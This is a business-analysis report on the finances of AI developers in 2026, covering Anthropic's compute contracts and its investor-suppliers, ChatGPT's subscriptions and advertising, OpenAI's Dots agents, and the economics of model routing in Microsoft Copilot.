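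Sean calculates that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic therefore has to grow or draw on its $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, which can cover the shortfall for a while. Its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases in June, and many can reduce their usage at little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes part of the risk on to them.

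Anthropic can leave its contracts with SpaceXAI fairly soon if demand disappoints, but it also risks losing the computing power they provide. From early 2027, SpaceXAI, which has its own chatbot, will be able to withdraw the capacity with three months' notice or ask for a higher price to keep providing it. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Three months at that rate would cost almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing between July and September.

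In these contracts, minimum payments and protection from hold-up tend to go together. Anthropic cannot easily leave Amazon before 2036, but Amazon would have to break a contract to take the capacity away. The price Anthropic pays per unit of that capacity is harder to judge because the company has withheld many of the prices from the published contracts.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

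Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. After the planned share sale, Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, as projected in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google's stake includes about $10 billion of shares it would buy alongside the offering.

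A cloud provider can afford to pay more than an ordinary investor for shares in a developer that buys its computing. If Amazon invests $5 billion and the developer spends all of it on Amazon's cloud at a gross margin of 40%, Amazon gets back $2 billion in gross profit, so the shares cost it a net $3 billion. The saving is smaller if the developer would have bought the computing from Amazon anyway, or if Amazon could have rented the same machines to someone else.

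Amazon's and Google's shares give them little formal control over Anthropic. The shares will generally carry no votes, and according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. The investors' contracts limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but each can waive its own limit. Amazon's projected stake is above 12%, so its limit gives Anthropic little protection.

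Owning shares in an AI developer gives a supplier only a weak reason to limit its demands. Amazon loses money when Anthropic does, but if it charges Anthropic an extra dollar, its 14.7% stake loses about 15 cents of value and Amazon is still 85 cents better off. The stake would deter Amazon only if its demands cost Anthropic nearly seven times what Amazon gained. Microsoft's larger stake in OpenAI gives it more reason for restraint, but the damage would still have to be almost four times the gain.

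The conditions on new funding may matter more than the shares. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but it can defer some of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity it uses or receives under their agreements. Zinner reports that Anthropic has beaten the revenue targets so far. If its sales fell short, Google could defer some of its funding when Anthropic most needed it, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google stayed the same.

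Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that have not turned into shares because of the 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

Chip suppliers also lend money. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent for equipment it leases to Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56. Anthropic can therefore obtain chips without paying for them at once, but it then pays well above the original rent for the computing.

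The investors have gained a great deal. In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mostly from its holding in Anthropic, according to 陆. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, writes that Amazon made more from Anthropic in a single quarter than it earned from advertising. Most of these gains are unrealized, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse them.

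Amazon therefore benefits when people use Claude or ChatGPT, as well as when they use its own assistants. The displacement argument, which treats the incumbent and the chatbot developer as opponents, doesn't account for incumbents that own shares in the developer.

### Selling through a cloud marketplace

A large company may take months to approve a new software supplier. If it already rents computers from Amazon, it can often buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace under its existing security approvals, receive one bill, and count the purchase towards spending it has already promised Amazon. Amazon collects the money, takes a fee, and passes on the rest to Anthropic.

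Marketplaces run by cloud providers brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026 but 44% for the first nine months, which implies a fall to about 40% in the third quarter. Sales through the marketplaces were still rising quickly, but Anthropic's other sales rose faster. Three months is too short a period to establish a trend, but the figures do contradict the claim that a developer selling to businesses has to go through cloud providers.

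Cloud providers charge Anthropic a moderate fee on sales through their marketplaces. 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, reports a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid about $351 million in 2025 on marketplace sales of $2.16 billion, or 16%. If cloud providers charged much more, Anthropic could offer customers a discount for buying directly or encourage them to use a cheaper marketplace. This would work less well with customers whose data and spending commitments are all with one provider.

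Amazon, Google and Microsoft get commercial information as well as a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. A provider with this information would know which customers spend the most and how low it would have to price its own model to win them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also writes that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

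A prospectus has to list possible risks, so including this one is not evidence that any provider has misused the information. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic describes the same arrangement as an advantage because the cloud providers' sales forces reach customers that it would struggle to reach alone.

Amazon and Google also collect payments from some of Anthropic's customers and hold the money for a time. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were collecting 60% of it. A dispute with either company could therefore delay payments from customers who had no part in the dispute.

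Now that OpenAI's products are available on Amazon's cloud, salespeople at both Amazon and Microsoft can offer customers Claude and OpenAI's products. OpenAI and Anthropic have each gained a new route to customers but lost some of the special attention they used to get from their main partners.

### Two ways to report the same sale

Anthropic and OpenAI report sales through partners differently, which makes their revenues hard to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud marketplace. The cloud provider keeps $20, and the developer spends $30 running the model.

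| | Developer reports the full price | Developer reports only its own share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model | $30 | $30 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 62.5% |
| Partner's cut, recorded as a sales cost | $20 | None |
| Profit | $50 | $50 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 50% | 62.5% |

Both developers are left with $50. The one that reports the full price appears larger and has a higher gross margin, but its profit is a smaller share of its revenue. An investor who values companies at 20 times revenue would value this sale at $2,000 for that developer and $1,600 for the other.

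Accounting rules allow a company to report the full price as revenue if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the service before the customer receives it. Anthropic argues that it qualifies because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering Claude. OpenAI told its investors and staff that reporting the full price had inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June 2026 Reuters report cited by 龙.

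The effect was much smaller in 2025, when subtracting the $351 million in fees would have reduced Anthropic's revenue by less than 8%. The effect grew with sales in 2026. At the same 16% rate, fees would have come to about $2.3 billion in the first nine months, so "billions" is a fair description of the full year.

Excluding cloud providers' estimated fees would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $16.96 billion to about $15.9 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

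### The FTC's concerns and the developers' answer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, began to study these partnerships in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

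The staff found that the cloud providers had obtained large shareholdings or rights to revenue, and some rights to be consulted or exercise control. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff described three ways the partnerships could harm competition, though they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers. Developers in the partnerships might find it harder to switch cloud providers. The cloud providers might also gain sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not get.

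OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that cloud providers now compete to serve them. The report appeared in the same month that Microsoft loosened its control over OpenAI's computing supply, and much has changed since. OpenAI now buys computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through three large cloud providers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's models without a regulator ordering it to.

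This is a good answer to the worry that one cloud provider could control a leading developer, but it is less convincing on switching. Anthropic can add suppliers, but its minimum payments stop it from dropping Google before 2033 or Amazon before 2036, except after a serious breach. The cloud providers competed for its business mainly before it signed, and it may not be able to use competition between them to bargain again until it needs more capacity. Even then, having a choice of suppliers does little to lower the price when all of them are nearly full, as Anthropic found when it needed computing at short notice in the third quarter.

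Developers still reveal information to their cloud providers when those providers compete with each other. Anthropic now shows its prices to several competitors instead of one or two. Microsoft also keeps extensive rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including the parameters of its models. A company with that access can learn from its partner, as Teece warned.

The FTC's concern about other developers has become more serious. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. Cloud providers have strong reasons to compete for customers of this size, but a smaller developer may find that OpenAI or Anthropic has already reserved the capacity it wants. Amazon and Microsoft's overlapping investments could also weaken competition. Each has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each would gain less than it once did from helping one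 developer take business from the other.

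## Earning money from a consumer chatbot

OpenAI's computing contracts commit it to large payments for years, but most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The consumer business depends on the small minority of users who subscribe, so a free assistant built into search or office software can damage it without taking many users away.

### A free rival and the users who pay

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 50 of them pay $20 a month. A free user costs $0.50 a month to serve. A subscriber costs $6, because subscribers ask more and harder questions. The developer takes in $1,000 a month and spends $775 serving everyone, which leaves $225 for research, training and other costs.

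A free assistant in a phone or a search page then improves so much that 20 subscribers cancel, though they keep using the chatbot's free version. The developer still has 1,000 users, but it now takes in $600 and spends $665, so it loses $65 before paying for any research.

| What happens | Revenue | Cost of serving users | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 users pay $20 | $1,000 | $775 | $225 |
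| 20 subscribers move to the free version | $600 | $665 | −$65 |
| 20 subscribers leave altogether | $600 | $655 | −$55 |
| All 50 stay, but the price falls to $15 | $750 | $775 | −$25 |
| All 50 stay, but 200 free users leave | $1,000 | $675 | $325 |

At $20 a month, the developer needs about 35 subscribers to cover the cost of serving 1,000 people. Losing free users improves the developer's finances for a while but hurts them later, because most new subscribers start as free users and advertisers pay to reach the free audience.

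Subscribers who make few requests are the most likely to cancel, and they are also the most profitable. If the 20 who cancel cost only $2 each to serve, the remaining 30 must cost almost $9 each, and the loss grows from $65 to $145.

Google has also given away the paid version of its chatbot. In October 2025 it began offering customers of the Indian phone network Jio a free 18-month Gemini subscription. A few days later, OpenAI offered users in India a free year of its cheapest plan.

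### ChatGPT's subscribers

In early December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). About one in twelve weekly users pays. The subscriber count includes business plans, whereas the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February covered only consumers.

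DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* separately reports more than 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them to the February subscriber count makes the comparison fairer. On that basis, subscribers rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or from 6.6% to 8.3% of weekly users. Google was expanding AI Overviews and AI Mode throughout these months, so a free rival has not yet reduced ChatGPT's paying share in the way the example describes.

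The paying share can rise while the average payment falls, because OpenAI now sells a cheaper plan.

| Plan | US price per month | Advertisements | Personal agent (Dots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Go | $8 at its American launch in January 2026 | Yes | No |
| Plus | $20 | No | Since December 2026 |
| Pro | From $100 | No | Since September 2026 |

OpenAI added a $500 monthly plan in September, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). The company first sold its Go plan in India in August 2025, for about $4.50.

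A cheaper plan can win back people who would otherwise pay nothing. If the 20 subscribers who cancelled in the example take an $8 plan that costs $2 to serve, the developer's $65 loss becomes a $65 gain. But if 10 of the remaining 30 subscribers also move down to the $8 plan, the developer loses $15. OpenAI has to keep the cheap plan limited enough that Plus subscribers don't switch to it, but better than what Google offers for free.

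OpenAI earned about $3.4 billion from consumer subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $23 a month from each of its 50 million consumer subscribers. That average was higher than the price of Plus, so subscribers on more expensive plans must have offset those on the cheaper Go plan.

Growth then stalled in the autumn. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, no higher than two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. This figure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI calculates it from active subscriptions plus a projection of customers' usage over a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI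 had expected in October and November, and that insiders blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

ChatGPT's audience seems to have stalled at the same time. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, early November and December, though rounding could hide tens of millions of new users. Embedded assistants were not necessarily responsible, because a weak model would also make people less willing to upgrade, and OpenAI's business customers, who have different alternatives, held back too.

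OpenAI has since reportedly told its employees to look for short-term revenue instead of more users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). It has good reason to, because it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), and was having trouble raising $20 billion from investors.

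### Advertising in ChatGPT

Olson (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described advertising as a last resort in 2024. OpenAI began testing advertisements with American users in February 2026. That month, Anthropic used Super Bowl advertising to promise that Claude would stay ad-free, and Altman called the campaign "dishonest".

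In May, OpenAI began letting businesses buy ad space themselves through an online tool. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system in more than 40 countries, according to Axios (2026), and most of their campaigns included payment per click or per result, such as a sale.

A search engine chooses advertisements mainly from the few words in a query. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a custom language model in ChatGPT infers what a person wants from several turns of conversation, runs an auction among advertisers, and places the winner's message. Auctions of this kind usually rank advertisers by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose someone is planning a trip to Peru. An insurer bids $4 a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, so showing its advertisement is worth 4 cents. A luggage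 maker bids only $1.50 but wins because its 3% chance of a click makes showing its advertisement worth 4.5 cents.

ChatGPT shows labeled advertisements below its answers. OpenAI says that advertising does not affect answers and that advertisers cannot read private conversations, according to 杨's *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (2026). Axios reports in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) that an OpenAI executive told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

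Users cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise. Even if it does, it could still have a reason to steer ChatGPT towards conversations about products, which earn more than conversations about history. Google has had the same incentive for more than twenty years, but its users can compare the paid links with unpaid ones, while a ChatGPT user sees one answer.

OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure probably overstates the normal level, because shops advertise heavily that week.

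These are annualized rates, and OpenAI has received much less. If the rate rose steadily between the published dates and stayed at $3 billion through December, advertising would bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. OpenAI's target for the year was $2.5 billion, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reach a $1 billion run rate*. At the pre-holiday rate, advertising was about 4% of the company's revenue.

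Advertisers disagree about whether ChatGPT ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* reports that shortly before the August announcement, several agencies wrote on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. Spending has tripled since then, counting the holiday peak. Some of the new money may come from companies that are only trying the ads out, so whether they renew those budgets in 2027 will be better evidence than the growth so far.

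### Whether advertisements drive people away

OpenAI shows advertisements to people on the Free and Go plans. Subscribers of all kinds make up 100 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users, so at least 91% of users are on one of these two plans. The share who see advertisements is lower, because OpenAI has not opened every country to advertisers and excludes users under 18.

ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in the 60 days before 2 November, while it was showing advertisements, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). The advertisements have evidently not driven users away en masse. There was a wave of uninstalls a few weeks after the advertisements launched in February, but WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* connects it with OpenAI's military contract.

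ChatGPT could still be losing users in the countries that have had advertisements longest, even as it grows worldwide. Its American daily users fell slightly in June, but this is weak evidence of such a loss because rival apps did worse that month.

Any effect may also take a long time to appear. The economists Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov studied an experiment in which the music service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months. People who heard more advertisements listened less, and the effect was three times as large over the whole period as it would have seemed after one month. They were also more likely to buy the ad-free version. Audio commercials interrupt the music, whereas ChatGPT's advertisements sit below the answer, so the effect on ChatGPT is probably weaker. But ten months of growth would not rule out an effect,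 and some people annoyed by the advertisements may subscribe to Plus.

Even at today's modest level, advertising changes the result of the worked example. Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year, spread across 1.1 billion people without a subscription, comes to about $1.80 each, or 15 cents a month. With only 30 subscribers and 970 free users, the developer would earn about $145 a month from advertising, which would turn its loss of $65 into a gain of $80. A free rival would have to take many more subscribers before serving the remaining users became unprofitable. The developer would still need far more than this gain to fund its research.

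### Commissions on purchases

OpenAI has also tried to earn a percentage of what people buy. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. The seller shipped the goods and paid OpenAI a fee on each completed order. Walmart and some shops that use Shopify's software joined later, and the reported fee for Shopify's merchants was 4%.

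A 4% commission on a $50 order would earn OpenAI $2, more than advertising brings in from the average free user in a year. But to match the $2 billion annual rate of its advertising revenue, OpenAI would need $50 billion of orders a year, roughly four times what people spend on Etsy.

In March 2026 OpenAI scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT and let merchants handle payment themselves, after few shops had joined and few people had used it. A Walmart executive said that month that shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. This was not an experiment, so the two groups may have been looking at different products. Shoppers also had to start again in ChatGPT, whereas Walmart's website already had their addresses, payment cards and half-filled baskets.

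For now, advertising suits ChatGPT better than commissions. People use a chatbot to decide which washing machine to buy and then order it from a shop they know. OpenAI can charge for the click that takes them to the shop, but it earns no commission on an order completed outside ChatGPT.

### What Google and Meta earn from each user

ChatGPT has a very large audience and earns little from most of it.

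| | Annual revenue | People | Revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advertising | $2 billion (rate before the 2026 holidays) | 1.1 billion weekly users without a subscription | $1.80 |
| ChatGPT consumer subscriptions | $14 billion (rate in early 2026) | 900 million weekly users | $15 |
| Google search advertising | $253 billion (rate in the third quarter of 2026) | About 4 billion, an assumption | $63 |
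| Meta, almost all advertising | $201 billion (2025) | About 3.5 billion daily users | $57 |

The comparison is rough, because Google does not publish how many people search and Meta counts daily users. But no reasonable adjustment would close a thirty-to-one gap in advertising. Google and Meta have had two decades to recruit advertisers, build tools that measure sales and fill their pages with paid placements.

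OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030, according to Digiday, which calculates that ad revenue would have to more than triple every year from its August level. That target equals $83 for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, more than Meta earns from each daily user. OpenAI would therefore need a much larger audience and would also have to catch up with the world's two most successful advertising companies.

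Google can afford to delay putting advertisements in the Gemini app. If each of the app's billion monthly users brought in $1.80 a year, Google would gain $1.8 billion, less than 1% of what it earns from search advertising. Google can forgo that revenue more easily than OpenAI can, and keeping the app free of advertisements gives ChatGPT's users a reason to try it.

Olson wrote in January 2026 that Google was preparing to run advertisements in its chatbot, Gemini, although Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, said the same month that Google had no plans to do so. Waiting to run them would cost Google more if people moved from search to Gemini, because it would lose searches that already earn money.

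Meta can profit from an assistant without showing advertisements in it. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI in most countries to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. For example, someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may later see an advertisement for boots on Instagram. OpenAI has no other popular product in which to show advertisements, so it has to show them in ChatGPT.

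### A browser and a device

OpenAI has tried to reach people without depending on another company's phone or browser. In October 2025 it released Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in. ChatGPT can read the open page, remember what the person looked at earlier and, for subscribers, click and type on websites. If people adopted Atlas, OpenAI would control the default search engine in their address bar, a position Google pays Apple and others large sums to hold.

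However, a browser, like Bing's chatbot, is hard to spread because people have to give up an old habit to use it. Atlas is built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, so Google's engineers do much of the work of maintaining the software it depends on. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI planned to combine Atlas, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in a single desktop application. That would put the browser in front of people who already use ChatGPT, just as incumbents spread their assistants by adding them to products people already use.

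OpenAI's own device is a longer-term plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. OpenAI told a court in February 2026 that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. The device would let OpenAI decide which assistant answers and what that assistant can hear or see. It would not give the assistant access to a person's messages or photographs, which would still be on an iPhone or Android phone.

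### Personal agents

OpenAI's latest attempt to make ChatGPT harder to replace is a personal agent called a Dot. Each Dot has its own computer in a data centre, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so it can keep working when its owner's phone is off. With permission, it can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers on the $100 plan and opened them to those on the $20 plan on 2 December, Forlini reports.

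OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after someone buys it. The buyer's Dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-matching policy, and starts a refund request once the buyer approves. An ordinary chatbot could explain how to ask for the refund, but the buyer would first have to notice the new price.

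Agents that work all day can easily cost more than a flat subscription brings in. In the worked example, the developer loses money on serving its users if the 50 subscribers, who pay $20 each, cost more than $10.50 each to serve. At the rates used earlier, one agent task every working day would add about $9 per subscriber, raising the cost from $6 to $15 and producing a loss of $225. If a cheaper model did the same tasks for a seventh of the cost, the developer would have about $160 left over.

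OpenAI says it has made roughly that improvement. It now routes many of a Dot's tasks to smaller models, and in a test of everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries, GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as the model Dots used at launch. OpenAI ran the test itself, and people may set more tasks if each one is cheaper. Still, the move from $100 to $20 within ten weeks suggests the saving is real, or that OpenAI was willing to lose money to keep up with Meta's Muse.

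People may find a personal agent harder to leave than a chatbot. Someone who changes agents loses stored memories and must reconnect email, calendar and shopping accounts, restart unfinished jobs such as a search for a flat, and learn how far to trust the new agent with money. Using two agents at once is also awkward, because both might accept the same invitation or order the same groceries. Agents could therefore reduce multihoming, the use of several competing services at once. Multihoming has so far protected ChatGPT from embedded assistants, but it has also allowed rivals to gain users.

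Users can switch agents more easily than it seems, because other companies hold their accounts. Their emails stay in Gmail or Outlook and their orders stay with the shop, so a new agent can read much of their history as soon as it gets access. Google's and Microsoft's own agents start with access to the emails.

A Dot also has to work inside products that OpenAI does not own. It connects to Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). Microsoft sells a competing assistant in Teams. Salesforce tightened Slack's rules in 2025 to stop other companies' AI products from copying and storing its customers' messages in bulk. Meta removed general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, from WhatsApp in January 2026 by changing its terms for businesses.

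Shops have their own reasons to refuse shopping agents. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertisements shown to people as they shop, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle ignores them. In November 2025, before it blocked Muse, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shopped on customers' behalf. A small shop that refused agents would mostly lose orders to its competitors. Amazon takes less of a risk because many customers would rather give up the agent than Amazon. Competition law will partly decide how far Amazon and other platforms may go in blocking agents.

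## Selling models to businesses that can switch

A developer can avoid many of the problems of a consumer chatbot by charging companies for the work its models do. Few of these customers use the service for free, and tasks that need more computing bring in more money. But companies employ people to compare suppliers, and many companies use models through software that can send the next request to a competitor.

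### Revenue that rises and falls with use

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about $13.1 billion, or 80% of its revenue, from businesses that pay according to how much they use, Kahn reports. The largest channel is the API, where customers pay per token with no minimum commitment, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Agents account for much of the demand. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reads and changes a company's code, runs tests and tries again when a test fails, which uses far more tokens than answering a person's questions.

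Suppose a company has 200 programmers, and each uses $15 of tokens per working day. With 20 working days in a month, the company pays $60,000, compared with $4,000 for 200 seats at $20 a month. But if the finance department limits each programmer to $5 a day, the developer's revenue falls to $20,000 the following month without anyone cancelling a contract.

So far, Anthropic's customers have mostly increased their spending. Rijo reports that by September 2026 more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Net revenue retention, which is a group of customers' current spending as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier, was about 900%. The research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140 to 170% before Anthropic published the figure. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over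 the same year. If the retention and revenue figures cover the same months, roughly three-quarters of its revenue comes from customers it already had a year earlier.

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls this revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". In June, customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of future purchases, which equals less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total covers only advance payments and arrangements that customers cannot cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). It shows how little customers have committed to buy, but it is a poor forecast of sales because it excludes usage that Anthropic merely expects.

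Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend. Suppose a customer uses $10 million of tokens a year at the normal price and accepts a 15% discount in return for a $7 million minimum. Anthropic receives $8.5 million instead of $10 million if the customer's usage holds steady, but $7 million instead of $5 million if it halves. That protection is worth the discount when the seller owes its own suppliers fixed amounts for years.

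Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long-term contracts and reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs. The finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, told Axios that nobody can make "a three- or five-year bet in this space", because another developer might jump ahead. A consultant also told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. This account is second-hand, but it helps explain why finance departments want spending limits.

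If customers did cut back, Anthropic could pay its suppliers from savings for a time. On 18 November it priced the 956 million shares it was selling at $83 each, for a total of about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That is slightly more than the commitments due in the year after September.

### OpenAI's business customers

OpenAI also sells API access, seats and a coding agent, but they make up a smaller part of its income. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned about $3.4 billion of its $5.7 billion in revenue from consumer subscriptions, leaving $2.3 billion from everything else. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $4.7 billion. If 80% of that came from consumption, as in the half-year as a whole, Anthropic's consumption revenue was more than one and a half times OpenAI's revenue outside consumer subscriptions. The comparison is rough because the two companies report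 sales through cloud providers differently, and outsiders cannot fully adjust for the difference.

OpenAI found that companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many tokens by March 2026 (cited in Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). Under a fixed fee per seat, that growth would raise OpenAI's costs without raising its revenue. Anthropic earns more from such growth, but its revenue also falls faster when customers economise.

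Microsoft's usage-based pricing is spreading too. The number of Copilot customers consuming credits rose by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026, according to Millward. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office customers to accept this kind of pricing more slowly than programmers have. Programming teams can often see what an agent produced for the money, but the benefit of a better-written email is harder to price.

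### How a router chooses a model

Copilot originally used only OpenAI's models. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, by the technology blogger rquickenden (2026), reports that Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot's chat in September 2026. Users can pick a model or leave the choice to an automatic mode. Microsoft says 90% of Copilot queries now go through this mode, which aims to find the best combination of quality, speed and cost. Nadella told investors that models therefore compete for every prompt.

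A router has to predict how well each model will do before it sees an answer. It can use the length of the request, the attached files, the program the user is working in, and records of how models did on similar requests. It then compares the expected benefit of a better answer with the extra price and delay. If a wrong answer is merely worthless and all models are equally fast, the most a supplier can charge and still win the request is:

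highest price = rival's price + value of a right answer × (supplier's success rate − rival's success rate)

The table applies this formula to invented examples.

| Request | Value of a right answer | Supplier's success rate | Best rival | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword an email | 10 cents | 99% | Small model, 95%, at 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Build a financial forecast | $5 | 80% | Small model, 30%, at 0.1 cents | $2.50 |
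| Build a financial forecast | $5 | 80% | Another frontier model, 78%, at 3 cents | 13 cents |

The developer of a frontier model can charge a high price for a hard task as long as no other model is nearly as good. Once a second developer's model comes within two percentage points, the most the first developer can charge for a forecast falls from $2.50 to 13 cents, even though the customer values the forecast as much as before. A small model limits the price of easy work in the same way.

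Microsoft's costs also differ by supplier. Under the April 2026 terms, it pays only for computing when it uses an OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic can charge a margin on Claude. If the rival in the last row cost Microsoft 1 cent to run instead of 3, Anthropic could charge only 11 cents. Microsoft collects the same $30 per seat whichever model answers and keeps what it saves by choosing a cheaper one, so it has a reason to give cost more weight than its customers would.

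OpenRouter, an independent marketplace, has less reason to favour a particular model because it has none of its own to promote. Demirer and colleagues report that it charges a 5.5% fee when users buy credits, whoever supplies the model they choose. It does, however, earn more from expensive requests.

### Who keeps the customer

A company that uses Claude through Copilot signs a contract with Microsoft, pays Microsoft and calls Microsoft if something goes wrong. The company's administrators decide who may use Claude, and Microsoft's data protection terms apply (Lamanna, 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). Anthropic gets requests from offices that its own sales staff might never have reached. But Microsoft can send fewer requests to Claude without asking the customer to change anything, and the person writing in Word may not notice.

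The platform's settings matter in Europe, where Claude is off by default in Copilot for organisations in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association. Microsoft plans to process European requests to Claude within the region by the end of 2026. That would remove one reason to leave Claude off, but an administrator still has to turn it on. Some other models, including ones that Microsoft operates, already process their data in the region.

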